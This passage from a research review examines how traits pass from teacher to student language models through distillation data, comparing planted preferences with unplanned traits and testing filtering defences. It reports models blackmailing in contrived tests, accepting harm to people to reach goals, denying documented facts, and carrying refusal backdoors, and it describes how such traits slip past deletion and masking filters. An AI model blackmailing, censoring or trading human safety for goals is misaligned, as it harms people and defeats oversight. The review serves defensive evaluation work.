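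Nothing in the training process distinguishes a trait that an experimenter planted from one that nobody chose. Egan and colleagues interpret the theorem by Cloud and colleagues to mean that any output of a trait-carrying teacher, on any subject, moves a student with the same starting weights towards that teacher.

In the geometrical version of the theorem, the student's first step is proportional to JᵀJΔ, where Δ is the difference between the teacher's weights and the student's. If Δ = P + N, where P is the planted change and N is every other change, the step is proportional to JᵀJP + JᵀJN, so the same matrix multiplies both parts. A defence that shrank every step by the same factor would weaken both equally.

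The formula also shows why the two parts may not arrive in equal strength. The overlap of the step with the planted change is proportional to:

|JP|² + (JP)·(JN)

The first term depends on how much the planted change affects the teacher's outputs on the carrier data, which can vary greatly between traits. The second term is negative if the planted change and the other changes push the outputs in opposite directions. The theorem guarantees only that the student does not move away from the teacher overall, so a single trait can become weaker in the student while the rest transfer.

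The argument is most convincing for defences that don't depend on what the trait is, such as replacing all of the teacher's answers. Results from penalising a student for moving towards a preference for owls don't show whether other traits would spread, however well the penalty works.

### Strength varies by trait, task and model

In their replication, van der Weijden and colleagues also tested preferences for actors and used chess moves as carrier data. Preferences for actors and politicians transmitted more strongly on average than those for animals, but only the difference for politicians was statistically significant. Chess moves transmitted preferences less strongly than numbers, especially in Qwen, and Ministral also acquired almost nothing from them. The effect grew for nearly every animal as the numbers were shortened from three digits to one, although the researchers had expected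 shorter numbers to transmit less because they leave the teacher less room to vary.

The researchers suggest that models may represent politicians more distinctively than animals. The log-odds scale may also exaggerate the difference.

The reversed effects for elephants, dogs and tigers each come from a single dataset, because all five students for an animal trained on the same 10,000 sequences. A new dataset from the same elephant-loving teacher might give a different result, so some of the apparent variation between traits may be variation between datasets.

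Draganov and colleagues tested many more traits by planting admiration for 30 public figures. For each figure, GPT-4.1 mini wrote 10,000 answers to open-ended prompts, and Gemma-3 students of three sizes trained on them. To see whether existing preferences predict transmission, the researchers also asked the models to pick the more admirable figure from every possible pair. The table shows nine of the figures. The last three columns give the rise, in percentage points, in how often the student named the figure when asked about people it admires.

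| Public figure | Comparisons won, 27B model | 4B student | 12B student | 27B student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nelson Mandela | 93% | 40 | 50 | 48 |
| Marie Curie | 90% | 58 | 38 | 46 |
| Rosa Parks | 82% | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Richard Feynman | 70% | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Isaac Newton | 68% | 4 | 4 | −4 |
| George Orwell | 67% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Albert Einstein | 62% | 18 | 56 | 42 |
| Serena Williams | 55% | 0 | 2 | 22 |
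| Neil Armstrong | 40% | 0 | 20 | 54 |

Over all 30 figures, the median rise was 2 points (one answer out of 50) in the two smaller students and 5 points in the largest, so a few figures account for most of the transmission. Figures that were already admired tended to gain more, but there were many exceptions. Feynman won 70% of his comparisons and gained one answer, while Armstrong won 40% and gained 27.

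Results from the smallest student (4B) only partly predicted those from the largest (27B). The five figures that rose most in the 4B student all rose by at least 38 points in the 27B student, but Armstrong, who rose most in the 27B student, did not rise in the 4B student.

The data may have had an effect even where this table shows a zero, because the questions let the student name anyone, and its admiration for Orwell could grow considerably without making him its first choice. The rises are also measured against the base model rather than clean controls, so the small ones may be drift. Still, an experimenter who happened to plant admiration for Orwell would have found almost no spread for a defence to stop, whereas planting admiration for Curie would have shown a great deal.

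### Planting one trait can raise another

A student may acquire a related trait instead of the planted one. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* reports that another trait usually gains more than the planted one, but this finding overstates the teacher's influence because gains over the base model include drift.

The researchers got stronger evidence by subtracting the row and column averages from the matrix of students and traits, which removes the drift that students share. In all 30 conditions they tested, the remaining effects were larger between related traits, such as similar colours or cities in the same region. The pattern of effects between groups of traits was also fairly consistent across five models, with median correlations of 0.46 to 0.72 depending on the type of trait. An experimenter can therefore predict roughly which other traits may rise, even if they can't predict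 how strong any one trait will be.

Real teachers also have many traits at once. To study how traits interact, the researchers prompted teachers to love two colours. They chose 50 pairs of colours whose prompts shift the model's activations in similar directions and 50 whose prompts shift them in opposing directions. Students' preference for one colour rose above the control while their preference for the other fell below it in 22% of the similar pairs and 58% of the opposing ones. The second term in the formula would suggest this result, although the formula assumes a change in the teacher's weights, and a prompt doesn't change them. A trait that transmits well on its own may therefore transmit weakly, or in reverse, when the teacher has other traits.

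### A trained disposition and a different base model

Most of the teachers above get their trait from a system prompt, and many share a base model with their students. Critics could reasonably object that a prompt such as "You love owls" creates an unusually strong and simple trait, and that developers often distil between different models.

*Imprinting* (Tang and Yen, 2026) tested a trained trait across different base models. The researchers fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-32B on 22 scenarios to make one teacher more willing to accept harm to people to reach a goal, and another less willing. On ManagerBench, which tests such goals against human safety, the harm-accepting teacher avoided harm in 25% of scenarios and the harm-avoiding one in 56%. Both teachers then answered science and reasoning questions unrelated to safety, and the researchers kept only the correct answers.

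The next table shows how often students avoided harm after training on these answers. In some runs, the researchers excluded divergence tokens (where the two teachers' predictions differ), which made up about 2% of the text. In others, they excluded the same number of tokens at random.

| Student | Excluded positions | Harm-avoiding teacher | Harm-accepting teacher | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 58.7% | 31.0% | 27.7 points |
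| Qwen2.5-7B | Random | 58.1% | 31.0% | 27.1 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Divergence tokens | 51.3% | 31.7% | 19.6 points |
| Granite-4.1-8B | None | 51.5% | 28.1% | 23.5 points |
| Granite-4.1-8B | Random | 53.6% | 27.5% | 26.1 points |
| Granite-4.1-8B | Divergence tokens | 46.3% | 36.8% | 9.5 points |

Without a defence, the gap between students was 23 to 28 points, not much less than the 31-point gap between their teachers. So trained traits are not always harder to transmit than prompted ones, and a different base model did not prevent the transfer.

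A defence that works against one trait may work less well against another. Masking divergence tokens stopped most of the transmission of animal preferences, but here it left 71% of the gap in Qwen and 40% in Granite. A developer relying on the animal result would have expected far more protection. Having another model rewrite the answers did not remove the difference between the teachers' students either.

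Ministral 8B also took on the disposition of its Qwen3-32B teachers, although it had acquired almost no preferences from number sequences or chess moves. Van der Weijden and colleagues had suggested identifying whatever protects Ministral, but the protection apparently does not extend to this trait and this kind of data.

Tang and Yen got weaker results with teachers based on Mistral-Small-3.2-24B, which barely affected Granite. They found no consistent change in how often students complied with harmful requests, so the transfer was fairly specific to the trained disposition. In the masking experiment they trained only one student per condition, and their significance tests cover variation between scenarios but not between training runs.

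### Traits that nobody planted

The closest comparison with natural traits is *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, a Google DeepMind research update that Josh Engels and colleagues published in June 2026. (SFT, or supervised fine-tuning, is training on example answers.) They studied three habits of Gemini 3 Flash: doubting that the year is 2026, blackmailing someone in a contrived test scenario, and expressing distress when told repeatedly that it is wrong.

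The researchers trained copies of the pretrained-only version of Gemini 3 Flash on four sets of answers to the same 10,000 prompts. The prompts came from the fine-tuning data of Olmo 3, an open model. One set was the original answers in that data, which two other open models had written. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1 each wrote one of the other sets.

Date confusion and blackmail appeared after training on Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers but not after training on Olmo's answers to the same prompts, so the answers must have caused the difference. Students of the three newer teachers roughly matched their teachers' rates, but the students doubted the date less often and blackmailed more often than their teachers did. Distress depended much more on the prompts than on the teacher, so even three traits of a single model did not spread the same way.

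The team then looked for the examples responsible. For date confusion, they selected the 734 prompts where Gemini or Olmo had mentioned a date, and for blackmail, the 540 where either had role-played. Replacing Gemini's answers to these prompts with Olmo's removed the trait, but deleting the prompts had almost no effect. After deletion, the student still has to infer how to behave from Gemini's other answers, whereas Olmo's answers show it a different behaviour.

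*Open distillation of hereditary traits* (Conmy, 2026) repeated the approach with open models and 20,000 prompts. The table covers two of the traits. The censorship figures are the share of documented facts about politically sensitive Chinese topics that the model denied.

| | Blackmail | Censorship |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | Gemma 4 31B, about 100% | Qwen3.5-9B, about 44% |
| Untrained student | Nemotron 3 Super, 4.7% | Llama-3.2-3B, about 1% |
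| Trained student | 25.8% | Over 30% |
| After deleting related examples | 26.2% | About 35% |
| After adding another model's answers | 8.7% | About 5% |

Deleting suspicious examples left 102% of the rise in blackmail over the untrained student's rate, while replacing the answers to 844 role-play prompts left 19%. The four filters in *Phantom Transfer* left a similar share, 94% to 105% on average, so deletion did little against either planted or natural traits. For censorship, a classifier found only four related examples to delete, so Conmy instead added 660 new prompts about China with honest answers from another model. When Qwen answered the same 660 prompts, the student's censorship rate rose to 48%.

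The usual owl experiment is a weaker match for how unplanned traits spread, because it uses number sequences, which rarely carry a preference between model families. Google DeepMind considers subliminal learning an unlikely cause of the Gemini results because Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro have different starting weights. If so, a defence tested on number sequences may block a different route from the one unplanned traits take. Preferences planted in ordinary text, as in *Phantom Transfer*, are probably a closer match.

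Unplanned traits are harder to measure cleanly than planted ones. No one has a copy of Gemma that differs only in its tendency to express distress, so Conmy used a Llama teacher for comparison, which differs from Gemma in many other ways. Students may also lack the ability to show a trait. Olmo rarely blackmails, but this may be because it rarely identifies the opportunity. Conmy also tested possible teachers for date confusion and found none, but the test missed the trait in the positive control, Gemini 3 Flash, which was already known to have it, so the null result was uninformative.

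Someone also has to notice an unplanned trait before anyone can test for it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a habit of mentioning goblins that grew over several generations of its models. Use of the word in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, but OpenAI traced the cause only months later. A reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality had favoured metaphors with creatures. That personality accounted for 2.5% of responses and 66.7% of goblin mentions, but mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in responses without it. OpenAI later found many goblins and other creatures in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. The creatures were visible in the data, so this was not subliminal learning, and no controlled comparison shows how much each generation passed on. But few experimenters would have thought to test for such a habit.

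### Mixed data

A dataset written entirely by one trait-carrying teacher could exaggerate the risk, because developers usually mix sources. Adding clean data weakened the preference for Catholicism that Draganov and colleagues planted, but with Gemini's traits the benefit depended on the trait. When researchers mixed Gemini's and Olmo's answers at random, date confusion rose steadily with Gemini's share, but a smaller share was enough to increase blackmail. Blackmail increased even when they used Gemini's answers for only 89 of the 10,000 prompts. All 89 came from a safety dataset, and at least one of the two models had refused each of them. A dilution test using only date confusion would therefore have underestimated the risk of blackmail.

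### Choosing a fair panel

A planted trait is a fair stand-in for an unplanned one if the two are similar in the ways that affect transmission. The teacher should have acquired the planted trait through a similar kind of training, at a realistic strength. The student, the kind of text and the share of data from the teacher should match the developer's plans. The planted trait should also affect the teacher's answers about as broadly as the unplanned one would. This condition is the hardest to check, because nobody has identified the unplanned trait.

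No single trait can meet these conditions for every threat. Mansurov and colleagues found that sampled text transferred improved benchmark scores to students but hardly any of a refusal backdoor, so testing only one of the two would have been misleading. A reasonable panel would include several kinds of trait.

| Trait | What it adds to the test |
|---|---|
| Several unrelated favourites | Shows how much transmission varies among simple preferences |
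| A trained disposition, such as accepting harm | Tests traits that appear in decisions, not in a single word |
| A skill, such as counting letters | Tests whether the defence also blocks abilities |
| Backdoors with common and rare triggers | Tests behaviour that is usually absent |
| A natural trait, such as censorship | Checks the planted results against a trait that the experimenter did not design |

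If a defence stops every trait in a randomly sampled panel, the formula for zero counts also puts an upper limit on the share of similar traits that could still get through. At 95% confidence, that limit is 95% after a test with one animal, 26% after ten traits and about 10% after 30. One success is therefore weak evidence that a defence stops other traits, and even these figures are optimistic because unplanned traits are not a random draw from any list.

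The experimenter should report the result for each trait, since a good average can hide a trait that the defence misses. It is best to choose and tune the defence without the natural trait, then use that trait as a final check. If the defence that performs best on the planted traits also performs best on the natural one, that is some evidence that planted traits predict how unplanned traits spread. No one appears to have published this comparison with the same models, data and defences throughout.
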